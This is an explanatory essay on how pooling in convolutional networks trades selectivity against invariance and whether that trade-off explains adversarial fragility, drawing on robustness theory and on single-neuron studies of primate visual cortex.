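# Selectivity, invariance and pooling in convolutional networks, and whether their trade-off explains adversarial fragility

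## Selectivity, invariance and small perturbations: the question

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which tests for the same local patterns at every position. Many of these networks also contain pooling layers, which record how strongly a pattern occurs in a neighborhood but not exactly where. Pooling lets the network tolerate small movements of the object, but it can also make two different images indistinguishable to later layers.

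In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make these networks misclassify it. If pooling removes some of the evidence that distinguishes classes, then perhaps a smaller change is enough to alter the network's decision. The question is whether pooling causes this fragility or merely occurs in the same networks.

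### Filters, pooling and stride

A filter is a small grid of weights learned in training. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it and adds up the products. The sum is the filter's response at that position, and sliding the filter across the image produces a map of responses. A simple nonlinear function usually follows, most often the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. According to a review of deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), first-layer filters typically detect edges, and later layers detect arrangements of edges, then parts of objects, then objects.

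Pooling replaces the responses of one filter within a window of positions with a single number. Maximum pooling uses the largest response, and average pooling uses the mean. The window can span a few positions or the whole image. The stride is the step from one window to the next, so a stride of 2 halves the number of values in each direction.

A row of seven pixels can show both the benefit and the drawback of pooling. The filter adds each pair of neighboring pixels, which gives six responses, and we pool over all six.

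| Pattern | Pixels | Responses | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bar | 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 2 1 0 0 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The same bar, one step right | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 2 1 0 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Two bars | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 | 1 2 1 1 2 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Two separate dots | 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Both kinds of pooling give the bar and its shifted copy the same value, which is the purpose of pooling. But maximum pooling also gives one bar and two bars the same value, and average pooling does the same for a bar and two separate dots.

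Before pooling, shifting the bar by one pixel shifts the responses by one place without changing their values. This is equivariance, meaning that transforming the input transforms the features in a matching, predictable way. After pooling over the whole row, the output stays the same when the bar shifts, and this is invariance. Both properties are defined for a particular transformation. For example, convolution is equivariant to shifts but generally not to rotations.

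A pooling layer with a stride above 1 may be neither invariant nor equivariant to a one-pixel shift. Suppose maximum pooling uses windows of two responses with a stride of 2. The bar in the first row then gives 2, 1, 0. Moving the bar two pixels right gives 0, 2, 1, the same numbers moved one place. Moving it only one pixel right gives 1, 2, 0, which is neither the original output nor a moved copy of it.

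### The selectivity–invariance dilemma

In their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues illustrated the problem with Samoyeds, a white and rather wolf-like breed of dog. Two photographs of Samoyeds can differ in almost every pixel if the pose and background differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds can be nearly identical pixel by pixel. A classifier must ignore the large differences between the Samoyeds but respond to the small ones that distinguish a Samoyed from a wolf. LeCun and colleagues called this the "selectivity–invariance dilemma", meaning that features should be selective for what matters to the task and invariant to what does not. LeCun (2009) had used almost the same phrase in lecture slides, where he remarked that multiple stages of features get around the dilemma. He and his colleagues were similarly optimistic in the 2015 review, writing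 that each layer of a deep network increases both selectivity and invariance. They also traced the pairing of convolution with pooling to the simple and complex cells of the visual cortex.

The toy patterns show the same mismatch. The bar differs from its shifted copy in two pixels and from the two dots in two pixels, by the same amounts, so we can't tell from the size of the change which one is harmless.

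Invariance risks merging different things, but it can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015) consider an object that fills a square of k by k pixels somewhere in an image of p by p pixels. They estimate that a linear learner needs fewer examples by a factor of (p/k)² if it receives every object already centered. For an object 50 pixels wide in an image 200 pixels wide, the factor is 16.

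They define the orbit of an image as the set of all its transformed versions, such as all its shifts. A representation is invariant if images on the same orbit always have the same features, and selective if images with the same features always lie on the same orbit. Invariance alone is trivial, because a function that gives every image the same output is invariant. Their definition of selectivity is stricter than most classifiers need. For example, a classifier that names dog breeds can safely give two different photographs of the same dog the same features. From here on, selectivity means telling apart inputs that differ in ways that matter for the task.

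The two properties are compatible even in the strict sense. Anselmi and colleagues prove that averages of nonlinear responses over a whole group of transformations can be both invariant and selective, provided the group is compact, as the group of rotations is. The table gives some idea of how this works. Neither the maximum nor the average alone separates all three patterns, but the two together do: (2, 2/3) for one bar, (2, 4/3) for two, and (1, 2/3) for the dots. The dilemma therefore depends on what a limited set of pooled features keeps.

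Merging two classes outright is the extreme case. Pooling may also leave them distinct but close together. *Understanding deep convolutional networks* (Mallat, 2016) describes the task of a representation as a trade-off between separation and contraction. The representation should shrink the variation in the data while keeping images of different classes at least some fixed distance apart in feature space. The effect of small perturbations depends on how much distance remains between the classes.

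### Small perturbations and their measurement

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. Its size is measured by a stated norm and kept within a bound. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The choice of norm affects what an attack looks like. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that perturbations with a small maximum norm alter every pixel slightly, while the 1-norm favors changes to a few pixels.

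A common limit in the maximum norm is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and changes by the full 8/255, these faint changes add up to a fairly large Euclidean distance of about 1.74.

Most attacks use the gradient of the network's loss, the quantity that training reduces. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel changes. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger test that takes many smaller steps and brings the perturbation back within the permitted size whenever it exceeds it.

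Clean accuracy is the share of test images a network classifies correctly without any attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack of a given size. A weak attack makes any network look robust, so researchers have tried to standardize the test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which requires no tuning by the user. It combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, a third attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail.

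Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, since some untried attack might succeed. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, flags entries for which attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them, a sign that the gradients are unreliable and the score too high. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues, on the other hand, that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch them. This objection matters for security in practice, but less for a question about mechanism, where the attack is a measuring tool.

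The main defense is adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that are perturbed throughout training to fool its current version. This takes a lot of computation and often lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### How far an input is from an error

The robust radius of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision there. A short argument bounds it from below. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Write g(x) for the score of the chosen class minus the score of some rival, so that g(x) is positive. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest factor by which g can stretch a distance between two inputs. A perturbation δ then changes g by at most L‖δ‖. For the rival to catch up, g has to fall all the way to zero, so L‖δ‖ must be at least g(x), and

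‖δ‖ ≥ g(x) / L.

When there are several rival classes, the guarantee is the smallest of these ratios. The illustration in LeCun and colleagues' review gives scores for a photograph of a Samoyed of 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon and 0.4 for white wolf. Suppose the Samoyed–papillon gap has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and the Samoyed–wolf gap has one of 40. Then no perturbation shorter than 10.3/10 = 1.03 can change the answer to papillon, but the guarantee for white wolf is only 15.6/40 = 0.39, so a smaller perturbation may be enough to change the answer to white wolf even though its score is much lower.

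Hein and Andriushchenko prove a sharper version that uses the Lipschitz constant only within a ball around the input. The bound is exact for linear classifiers. A local constant is needed because a good classifier should be nearly flat within each class and change steeply between classes. The steep zones raise the global constant, which applies even to inputs far from them. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

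It also shows how individually negligible effects can add up across many dimensions. Suppose the score gap is a linear function of 3,072 input values, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01, and equals 0.5 at some image. In the maximum norm, the relevant constant is the sum of the absolute weights, 30.72, so changing each value by about 0.016 (roughly four brightness steps) can close the gap.

A fragile input must therefore have a score gap that is small relative to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both by ten, so the robust radius doesn't change. This complicates any quick argument about pooling, because taking a maximum or an average never increases the Euclidean distance between two sets of responses. Pooling can therefore shrink both the effect of a perturbation and the difference between classes, and it does harm only if it shrinks the difference between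 classes more.

### Along the orbit and off it

Shift invariance means that the output stays the same when the input is shifted. The shifted copies of an image form its orbit, which has two dimensions, horizontal and vertical, within a space of thousands. An adversarial perturbation can point in any direction in that space. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, split a perturbation into a part along the orbit and a part at right angles to it. Invariance limits the effect of only the part along the orbit.

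Models can be fragile along the orbit. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) allowed an adversary only to shift the image by up to six pixels, and the baseline models lost 25% of their accuracy in the smaller size and 14% in the larger. These were vision transformers, which use a mechanism called attention in place of most convolutions. This fragility is a failure of invariance. It differs from fragility to the usual small-norm attack, because a one-pixel shift can change the pixels at a sharp edge by far more than 8/255.

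The row of pixels shows that invariance need not reduce robustness. The task is to tell one bar from two, and for simplicity pixel values can go outside the range from 0 to 1. A classifier with average pooling can put its threshold at 1, midway between 2/3 and 4/3. Raising every pixel by ε raises the average response by 2ε, so ε = 1/6 is enough to turn one bar into "two". A classifier without pooling can add the fifth and sixth pixels, again with a threshold of 1. An error then takes ε = 1/2, three times as much, but this classifier fails when the single bar moves to those two pixels. A third classifier can compare the row with every shifted copy of both patterns and pick the nearest in the maximum norm. It is invariant and its robust radius is also 1/2, so the first classifier's smaller radius comes from averaging rather than from invariance itself.

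Theory supports the point beyond toy cases. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) studies features computed by comparing an image-sized template with every transformed copy of the input and keeping the best match. For shifts that wrap around the edges, this is convolution followed by maximum pooling over the whole image. Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023), in *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory*, judge invariant features by how evenly they preserve the distance between orbits. An orbit is the set of all transformed copies of an input, and the distance between two orbits is the distance between their closest members. Tsoukanis (2026), in *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups*, proves that if features from a broad class that includes max filters separate all orbits, the distance between features is always at least a fixed fraction of the distance between orbits.

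However, the proof does not give the size of the fraction. The guarantee in *Group-invariant max filtering* shrinks roughly with the square of the number of transformations, and a 32 by 32 image has 1,024 whole-pixel shifts. That guarantee is for the worst case and is probably pessimistic. Tsoukanis also cites a result that sum pooling after a rectifier has no such lower bound, so the kind of pooling matters.

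Conversely, a network can be fragile without being invariant. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, analyze untrained convolutional networks with random weights and no pooling. With high probability, a single gradient step flips the decision. For typical inputs, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of values in it. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, 1/√d is about 1/388. The proof closely follows the radius bound. It shows that the score is at most a constant, that the length of its gradient is at least a constant, and that the gradient barely changes nearby. The theorem assumes a fixed depth, layers that narrow and a smooth nonlinearity, and trained networks may behave differently. Still, it rules out the claim that convolutional networks are fragile only because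 they pool.

### Four explanations

Neither property implies the other, but one could still produce the other in the networks people build. Four explanations are possible, and more than one could be partly right.

(a) Pooling discards the evidence that separated the classes widely. Mallat notes that averaging over a window removes all variation finer than the window, and averaging over the whole image removes nearly all information. The remaining information may still be enough to classify clean images correctly, but by a smaller margin. The fall from 1/2 to 1/6 in the toy task is a simple example of this explanation.

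(b) Later layers amplify what pooling has shrunk. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, falls as the score gaps grow, so if pooling leaves the classes close together, training can lower the loss by making later weights large. Mallat connects the instability of some deep networks to layers whose weight matrices have a norm above 1, which magnify small perturbations, an effect that compounds with depth. But magnifying all directions equally leaves the robust radius unchanged, so large weights alone are not evidence for explanation (b). It requires the later layers to stretch other directions more than the ones that separate the classes.

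(c) Real networks fail to be invariant because they sample too coarsely. Strides above 1 cause aliasing, in which fine detail reappears as false coarse detail, so the output changes with small shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that accuracy peaked when the shift matched the pooling stride and dipped in between. The bar's pooled output likewise kept its values after a shift of two pixels but not after a shift of one. This challenges the premise of the trade-off, because if fragile networks never had the invariance in question, they cannot have lost robustness by gaining it.

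(d) Training produces both invariance and fragility, so the two are correlated without either causing the other. The data and the loss determine which features a network relies on, and could make those features insensitive to some changes and oversensitive to others. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) identifies cross-entropy as a major reason why networks ignore changes that ought to alter the answer, since it gives no incentive to use every feature that bears on the class. A factor unrelated to pooling may also contribute. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows in synthetic settings that fragility can arise when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that changing the representation of one concept disturbs others.

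### What would show causation

An informative experiment changes the invariance while holding the filters, the data and the clean accuracy fixed. Comparing a network that pools heavily with one that pools little is not enough, because such networks usually differ in many other ways. Different filters can stretch distances differently before any pooling, and different data can change what the network relies on. A network with lower clean accuracy also has more images near or past the decision boundary, which lowers robust accuracy regardless of pooling.

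*On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) added a term to the training loss that raised or lowered class selectivity, meaning how strongly single units favor one class over the others. In ResNet20, a small image classifier, lowering class selectivity made the network more vulnerable to FGSM and PGD attacks but more robust to ordinary image corruptions. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing networks would be. However, it also retrained the filters each time and changed clean accuracy, which makes the effect of selectivity hard to isolate. Class selectivity in single units is also not the same as invariance to shifts.

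The four explanations predict different outcomes. If (a) is right, widening the pooling window over fixed filters should lower the robust radius even with the best possible readout (the classifier on top of the features). If (b) is right, a readout that limits the uneven stretching should recover much of the lost radius from the same pooled features. If (c) is right, networks with better sampling should become more invariant to shifts without becoming more fragile. If (d) is right, changing the training under a fixed architecture should change robustness a great deal, while changing the pooling under fixed training should change it little. No experiment can hold everything else fixed, because a readout trained on unpooled features has to be retrained for pooled ones.

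## Pooling and selectivity in the primate visual cortex

Convolutional networks pair filters with pooling, a design taken from the visual cortex. The later stages of the cortex pool over large parts of the visual field, yet people and monkeys don't seem to mistake a dog for an unrelated object when the picture is slightly altered. If the trade-off between selectivity and invariance makes networks fragile, it should make the brain fragile too, unless something in the brain prevents it.

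Signals from the eyes enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1) and pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects or large parts of them. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field in which a stimulus can change its firing rate, and receptive fields are larger in each successive area. Neuroscientists refer to partial invariance as tolerance. A neuron is tolerant to position, size, contrast or clutter to the extent that its response persists when these change.

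### Simple and complex cells

Around 1960, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in V1 of cats, and later of monkeys, while showing them bars and edges of light. They found two main types of cell. The receptive field of a simple cell contains elongated zones side by side. Light in some zones raises the firing rate and light in others lowers it, so the cell fires strongly to a bar of the right orientation in the right place, and much less when the bar moves into a neighboring zone. A complex cell also requires a particular orientation, but it fires wherever the bar lies in its receptive field.

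Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells that share an orientation but differ in position. In a convolutional network, a simple cell corresponds to a filter at one position, and a complex cell to a pooling unit. Sharpee, Kouh and Reynolds (2013) note in *Trade-off between curvature tuning and position invariance in visual area V4* that the components of a complex cell have similar orientations and stripe widths but different phases, so their light and dark zones fall in different places. Pooling over phase discards the exact position of a bar, and can also discard whether it is lighter or darker than its surroundings. Pooling preserves orientation because all the pooled cells share it.

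### The HMAX model

In 1999, Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio extended this scheme to the whole path from V1 to IT. Their model, HMAX, alternates two operations. The first compares a unit's inputs x₁, …, xₙ with a stored pattern w₁, …, wₙ and gives the response

y = exp(−Σ(xᵢ − wᵢ)² / 2σ²).

The response is 1 for a perfect match and falls when any input departs from its stored value, faster if σ is small. This resembles a logical AND, since the response is high only if every input matches. The second operation takes the maximum of a unit's inputs, which resembles a logical OR because one strong input is enough to make the response high.

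The original model has five steps:

1. Filters like simple cells look for bars in four orientations, at every position and in several sizes.
2. Units like complex cells take the maximum for each orientation over neighboring positions and similar sizes.
3. Template units each look at a square of four neighboring pooled units. Each of the four can have any of the four orientations, which gives 4⁴ = 256 templates.
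4. A second pooling layer takes the maximum for each template over all positions and sizes, leaving 256 numbers for the whole image.
5. Units at the top compare these numbers with the pattern that one view of a known object produced.

Riesenhuber and Poggio preferred the maximum to a sum partly because clutter affects the maximum less. A second object in the pooling window always adds to a sum, but it changes the maximum only if it matches the template better than the first object does.

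HMAX preserves some selectivity by pooling over small windows before it combines features. The template in step 3 therefore still receives the rough arrangement of the bars, and only the finished combination is pooled over the whole image. If the model instead took the maximum for vertical bars and for horizontal bars over the whole image before combining them, an L, a T and two unconnected bars would all give the same result. The small windows also limit the tolerance. In one of the later versions, which have more layers, alternating the two operations is not equivalent to a single OR at the top, according to the supplement by Zoccolan and colleagues, so the top units are only partly invariant to position and size.

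### Selectivity and tolerance in single IT neurons

In principle, a neuron could be both fully selective for one object and fully tolerant of changes in its size, its position and the objects around it. A neuron that responded only to a combination of features unique to that object might achieve this. Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues (2007) tested this idea in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* by measuring selectivity and tolerance in the same neurons.

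Two monkeys watched grayscale pictures at a rate of five per second while an electrode recorded from 94 neurons in the front part of IT, 60 in one monkey and 34 in the other. The monkeys earned a reward for moving their eyes to a set location when a red triangle appeared. The 213 stimuli were the same for every neuron: 188 photographs of objects (two from each of 94 categories), 15 objects from sets of computer-blended shapes, five textures, four faint versions of one of the objects and a blank frame.

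The researchers measured selectivity by the sparseness of a neuron's responses. If Rᵢ is the response to stimulus i and n is the number of stimuli, sparseness is

S = [1 − (ΣRᵢ/n)² / (ΣRᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n).

The fraction inside the brackets is the squared mean response divided by the mean squared response. If the neuron responds equally to every stimulus, the two are equal and S is 0, while a neuron that responds to only one stimulus has an S of 1. Responses of 20, 10, 5 and 5 spikes per second to four stimuli give S = 0.36, close to the average of 0.40 that Zoccolan and colleagues found. The values for their neurons ranged from 0.05 to 0.94.

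For tolerance, they took an object that drove the neuron strongly (the reference object) and changed its appearance in four ways:

- **Position.** They showed it at nine heights in the visual field and fitted a bell curve to the responses. Twice the curve's standard deviation, in degrees of visual angle, was the position tolerance.
- **Size.** They showed it at 1, 2, 4 and 6 degrees. Size tolerance is the average response at the less effective sizes, as a share of the best response.
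- **Contrast.** They reduced the contrast from about 33% to 3%, 2% and 1.5%. Contrast tolerance is the share of the original response that remained on average.
- **Clutter.** They added a second object, the flanker, that drove the neuron poorly by itself. Clutter tolerance is (R_pair − R_flanker) / (R_reference − R_flanker), averaged over up to six flankers. It is 1 if the flanker makes no difference and 0.5 if the response to the pair is the average of the responses to the two objects alone.

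They also measured selectivity a second way in 49 of the neurons, by how sharply the response fell across five shapes that blended gradually from one object into another, such as one car into another car. Both measures correlated negatively with all four kinds of tolerance. The table gives the correlations for neurons that fired at least 10 spikes per second to the reference object, with the number of neurons in parentheses.

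| Tolerance to | Correlation with sparseness | Correlation with tuning to blended shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.39 (77) | −0.26 (41) |
| Size | −0.33 (52) | −0.47 (26) |
| Contrast | −0.32 (85) | −0.52 (48) |
| Clutter | −0.35 (88) | −0.38 (48) |

All eight correlations are statistically significant but modest, and even the largest, −0.52, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between neurons. Receptive fields were more than twice as wide in the least selective third of the sparseness range as in the most selective third. The least selective neurons hardly reacted to a flanker, while the most selective ones had a clutter tolerance near 0.5.

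Background firing could produce part of this pattern by itself. Adding 10 spikes per second to each of the four responses above makes them 30, 20, 15 and 15, and sparseness drops from 0.36 to 0.11. If a change of size cuts a response from 20 to 5, size tolerance is 0.25, but with the extra 10 spikes per second it is 15/30 = 0.5. Neurons with a high background rate would therefore look both less selective and more tolerant. When Zoccolan and colleagues subtracted the background, the correlation of sparseness with size tolerance weakened to −0.21, which was no longer significant, and its correlation with contrast tolerance weakened to −0.18. The position and clutter measures already cancel the background, and the correlations of blended-shape tuning with size and contrast tolerance stayed at −0.45. So the trade-off is real, though for size and contrast it depends more on the measure of selectivity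 than the table suggests.

### Why AND-like tuning produces the trade-off

The template operation in HMAX predicts a trade-off of this kind. Suppose a unit has σ = 0.5, shifting its preferred object changes each input by 0.2, and swapping it for a different object changes each input by 0.5. With 5 inputs, the response falls to 0.67 for the shift and to 0.08 for the different object. With 20 inputs, it falls to 0.20 for the shift and to 0.00005 for the different object. The unit with 20 inputs is far more selective but less tolerant, because the shift changes each added input and so lowers the response further. Reducing σ has the same effect as adding inputs.

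Zoccolan and colleagues simulated such units and found the trade-off whether they varied the number of inputs or the width of the tuning. This simulation left out the pooling that the brain might use to protect tolerance, so they also ran the 213 images through a multilayer successor of HMAX. The trade-off appeared there too, even though the model's lower layers pool by taking maxima over position and size. Pooling reduces how much a shift changes each input, but a unit with more inputs or sharper tuning still reacts more to any change that remains.

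In this account, the trade-off comes mainly from the template stage, where units lose tolerance because they respond only to close matches. The concern about convolutional networks is nearly the reverse, that pooling reduces selectivity by discarding evidence.

### Curvature and position in V4

Sharpee and colleagues found a related trade-off one stage earlier, in V4, and here pooling is the likely cause. They recorded from neurons in two monkeys that watched clips of natural scenes, with an average of about 30,000 frames per neuron. They fitted a model to each neuron that compares the image with a pair of patterns at many positions and takes the maximum over a window of adjustable size. The size of the best-fitting window measures the neuron's position invariance, and the patterns show what it responds to.

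Of 109 V4 neurons, 57 were best described by position invariance within a limited window, 36 by no position invariance and 16 by unlimited invariance. In 38 of the 57 neurons with a limited window, the preferred patterns resembled a straight or curved piece of contour. Neurons that preferred tighter curves had smaller windows (p = 0.005). In *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex*, Sharpee (2016) describes these patterns as pairs of even- and odd-symmetric profiles along a curve. Complex cells in V1 have similar pairs along straight lines.

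Sharpee and colleagues concluded that neurons with less invariance collect their strongest inputs from a narrower region. A higher firing threshold could also produce smaller windows. Two neurons might pool over the same region, and the one with the higher threshold would fire only near the center, where its input is strongest. But a higher threshold should also make responses sparser, and the study found no relation between threshold and sparseness. The researchers also tested their method on artificial neurons whose curvature and invariance were unrelated, and it correctly found no correlation. The curve fits often failed for sharply bent patterns, so the analysis left out all neurons with no position invariance. The trade-off is therefore established only for the middle of the range.

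### Selectivity and tolerance rise together between areas

Selectivity and tolerance both increase from V4 to IT. If each gain in tolerance instead required an equal loss of selectivity, a long series of pooling stages would end with neurons that respond to almost anything. Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared how well groups of neurons in the two areas distinguish images. Both groups did about equally well with natural images. Scrambling the images, which keeps many local features but destroys their arrangement, affected the IT group much more, so IT neurons depend more on particular combinations of features. The IT group was also better at recognizing objects across changes in position, size and background.

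IT neurons require more complicated combinations of features than V4 neurons do, but they respond to a similar fraction of images. Rust and DiCarlo (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness along the Ventral Visual Stream*, found that the average neuron in either area fires at more than half its highest observed rate to about 10% of natural images. Requiring a rarer combination reduces the number of suitable images, but accepting the combination in more places and sizes increases it, and the two effects roughly cancel.

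This weakens the evidence from sparseness. If two neurons detect the same curve, one only at the center of the visual field and the other anywhere within 10 degrees, the second will respond to many more photographs. Its sparseness is therefore lower, even though both neurons tell curves apart equally well. Sparseness would then correlate negatively with tolerance even if selectivity for shape were unrelated to tolerance. Rust and DiCarlo did find that, within both V4 and IT, sparseness rises with selectivity for combinations and falls with tolerance.

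The blended shapes in the 2007 experiment avoid most of this problem because the object stays in place while its shape changes, and the correlations were still negative. But Sharpee and colleagues note that earlier work, which measured selectivity by comparing responses to natural and scrambled images, found no significant relation with tolerance. They attribute the disagreement to the different measures and count their own result on curvature as support for a trade-off. Whether single neurons trade selectivity for tolerance therefore depends partly on the kind of selectivity being measured. The answer is clearer between areas, where extra template stages can add selectivity while extra pooling adds tolerance.

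### One sharpness of tuning

Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, dispute that even single neurons show a trade-off. They recorded from 99 IT neurons in two monkeys while showing them 116 stimuli. These were made from eight silhouettes, including a camel, a jeep and a jug, by blending them into one another and by varying their size, position and orientation.

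Neurons that responded to few of the eight silhouettes were also sharply tuned to small changes in shape (r = 0.90) and to changes in size (r = 0.76). In a separate set of 28 neurons, those selective for shapes were also selective for textures (r = 0.68). Zhivago and Arun conclude that each neuron has a characteristic sharpness of tuning that applies to every kind of change. On this account, sharp tuning makes a neuron both selective for shape and intolerant to changes in position, so there is no trade-off in which the neuron loses tolerance to gain selectivity.

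Zhivago and Arun then distinguished two kinds of tolerance. Absolute tolerance is the extent to which a neuron's firing rate stays the same under a transformation, which is what the 2007 experiment measured. Relative tolerance is the extent to which the neuron's ranking of objects by firing rate stays the same. A neuron that fires at 40 to a camel and 20 to a jeep, but at 10 and 5 when both pictures are smaller, has poor absolute tolerance but perfect relative tolerance. To measure relative tolerance to size, they correlated the responses to the eight silhouettes at one size with those at another.

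Sparseness correlated strongly and negatively with absolute tolerance to size, position and orientation (−0.81, −0.77 and −0.85), though removing background firing weakened these correlations (−0.46, −0.51 and −0.66). Sparseness correlated positively with relative tolerance to the same changes (0.55, 0.39 and 0.33). Sharply tuned neurons have a wider range of responses, which alone could make their order of preference look more stable. Correcting for this reduced the positive correlations to 0.31, 0.26 and 0.23, but they remained significant.

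The template formula gives both results. In the example with 5 inputs, the response to the shifted preferred object (0.67) is about 8 times the response to the different object (0.08). With 20 inputs, the response to the shifted object is only 0.20, but still more than 4,000 times the response to the different object. The sharper unit therefore loses more of its response when the object shifts but separates the two objects more clearly, at least until its response is too weak to stand out from noise. So Zhivago and Arun's account fits the mechanism Zoccolan and colleagues proposed, and the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

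Even in Zoccolan and colleagues' 2007 data, neurons rarely reversed their preference between an effective and an ineffective object. Highly selective neurons did so in 15% of position tests, no size tests and 23% of contrast tests. The reversals were typically small and occurred where both responses were already weak. *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* found stable preferences in roughly half of the recorded neurons, whose responses to the original and transformed objects correlated at about 0.8.

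### What a population can recover

The next stage of the brain receives signals from many neurons, and it can recover an invariance that none of them has. Suppose neuron A fires at 20 to a face and 10 to a car when the pictures are at the center, and at 8 and 4 when they are near the edge. Neuron B has the opposite preference, firing at 10 to a face and 20 to a car at the center, and at 4 and 8 near the edge. No threshold on A alone can separate faces from cars, because a face near the edge (8) drives it less than a car at the center (10). But the difference A − B is 10 or 4 for a face and −10 or −4 for a car, so its sign separates them at both positions.

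*Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports a similar effect for contrast in V4. At most recording sites, an opposing change in contrast could cancel the extra response to a natural texture, so a change in response at one site could come from either texture or contrast. But when the researchers used the whole group of sites and removed the direction of activity that corresponds to contrast, a linear classifier reliably told low-contrast textures from high-contrast noise.

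This limits what we can infer from recordings of single neurons about the trade-off in a whole visual system. A population could be both selective and invariant even if every neuron in it trades one for the other. Clutter may be an exception. Zoccolan and colleagues argue that combining neurons probably solves the problem of position and size. But they find it less obvious that neurons with little tolerance to clutter can support recognition in a crowded scene, since there is no limit to the objects that might appear next to the one of interest.

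The population in the example classifies correctly both at the center and near the edge, but the gap between the classes shrinks from 20 to 8, so a smaller disturbance could close it near the edge.

### Adversarial attacks on IT neurons

Shifts and changes of size alter many pixels by large amounts, so none of these recordings tests sensitivity to small perturbations. Random noise isn't an adequate test either, because images have so many dimensions that a random direction is very unlikely to be close to the worst one. Ordinary adversarial attacks find such directions by computing the network's gradient, which no one can do for a monkey's brain.

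Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, avoided this problem by attacking a model of the neurons instead. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and added 21 outputs, one for each recording site in a monkey's IT. A site can record several neurons at once. For each site, they used PGD to find the perturbations that should raise or lower its firing most. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, retrained the model on the recorded responses and repeated the process over six days. At the smallest perturbation size, the attacks on the last day changed the responses 2.7 times as much as those on the second day.

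They measured sensitivity as the largest change in response that a perturbation of a given Euclidean length can produce. They averaged this change over images and divided it by the standard deviation of the site's responses to unperturbed images. A value of 1 means that the perturbation changes the response about as much as the response normally varies from one image to another. The same calculation works for a unit in a network, so they could compare sites and units directly.

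In an ordinary ResNet-50, attacks moved the units in the last layer before the classifier by more than 10 standard deviations on average. IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, but two adversarially trained networks, including a ResNet-50, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The attacks on the networks used exact gradients, while those on the monkey relied on an imperfect model, so the true sensitivity of the IT sites can only be higher than measured.

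The perturbations could also overturn a site's apparent preference for a category. Guo and colleagues perturbed images from the category that drove a site least (dogs, for one site). With perturbations of average Euclidean size 4.0, these images drove the site as strongly as its preferred category did. At a size of 10, the average response reached 310 spikes per second, well above the 216 for the preferred categories, but the perturbed images usually didn't look like those categories. Every site was sensitive, and responses changed even at a size of 1, which is smaller than the 1.73 for turning a single pixel from black to white.

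Two comparisons in these results bear on whether pooling causes fragility. The ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 have the same architecture, and both average each feature map over the whole image just before the layer that Guo and colleagues measured, but their units differed about tenfold in sensitivity. So heavy pooling doesn't determine the sensitivity of the units that follow it, and training matters a great deal. The IT sites also belong to a system that pools, and their sensitivity was much closer to that of the robust networks than to that of the ordinary one.

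If the trade-off in single neurons did explain adversarial sensitivity, the selective, intolerant neurons might well be the fragile ones, which would be unexpected. Near its stored pattern, a sharply tuned template unit reacts more to any change in its inputs, whether from a shift or an attack. Far from that pattern, the unit barely responds, so a small change has little effect. A direct test would measure tolerance and adversarial sensitivity in the same neurons.

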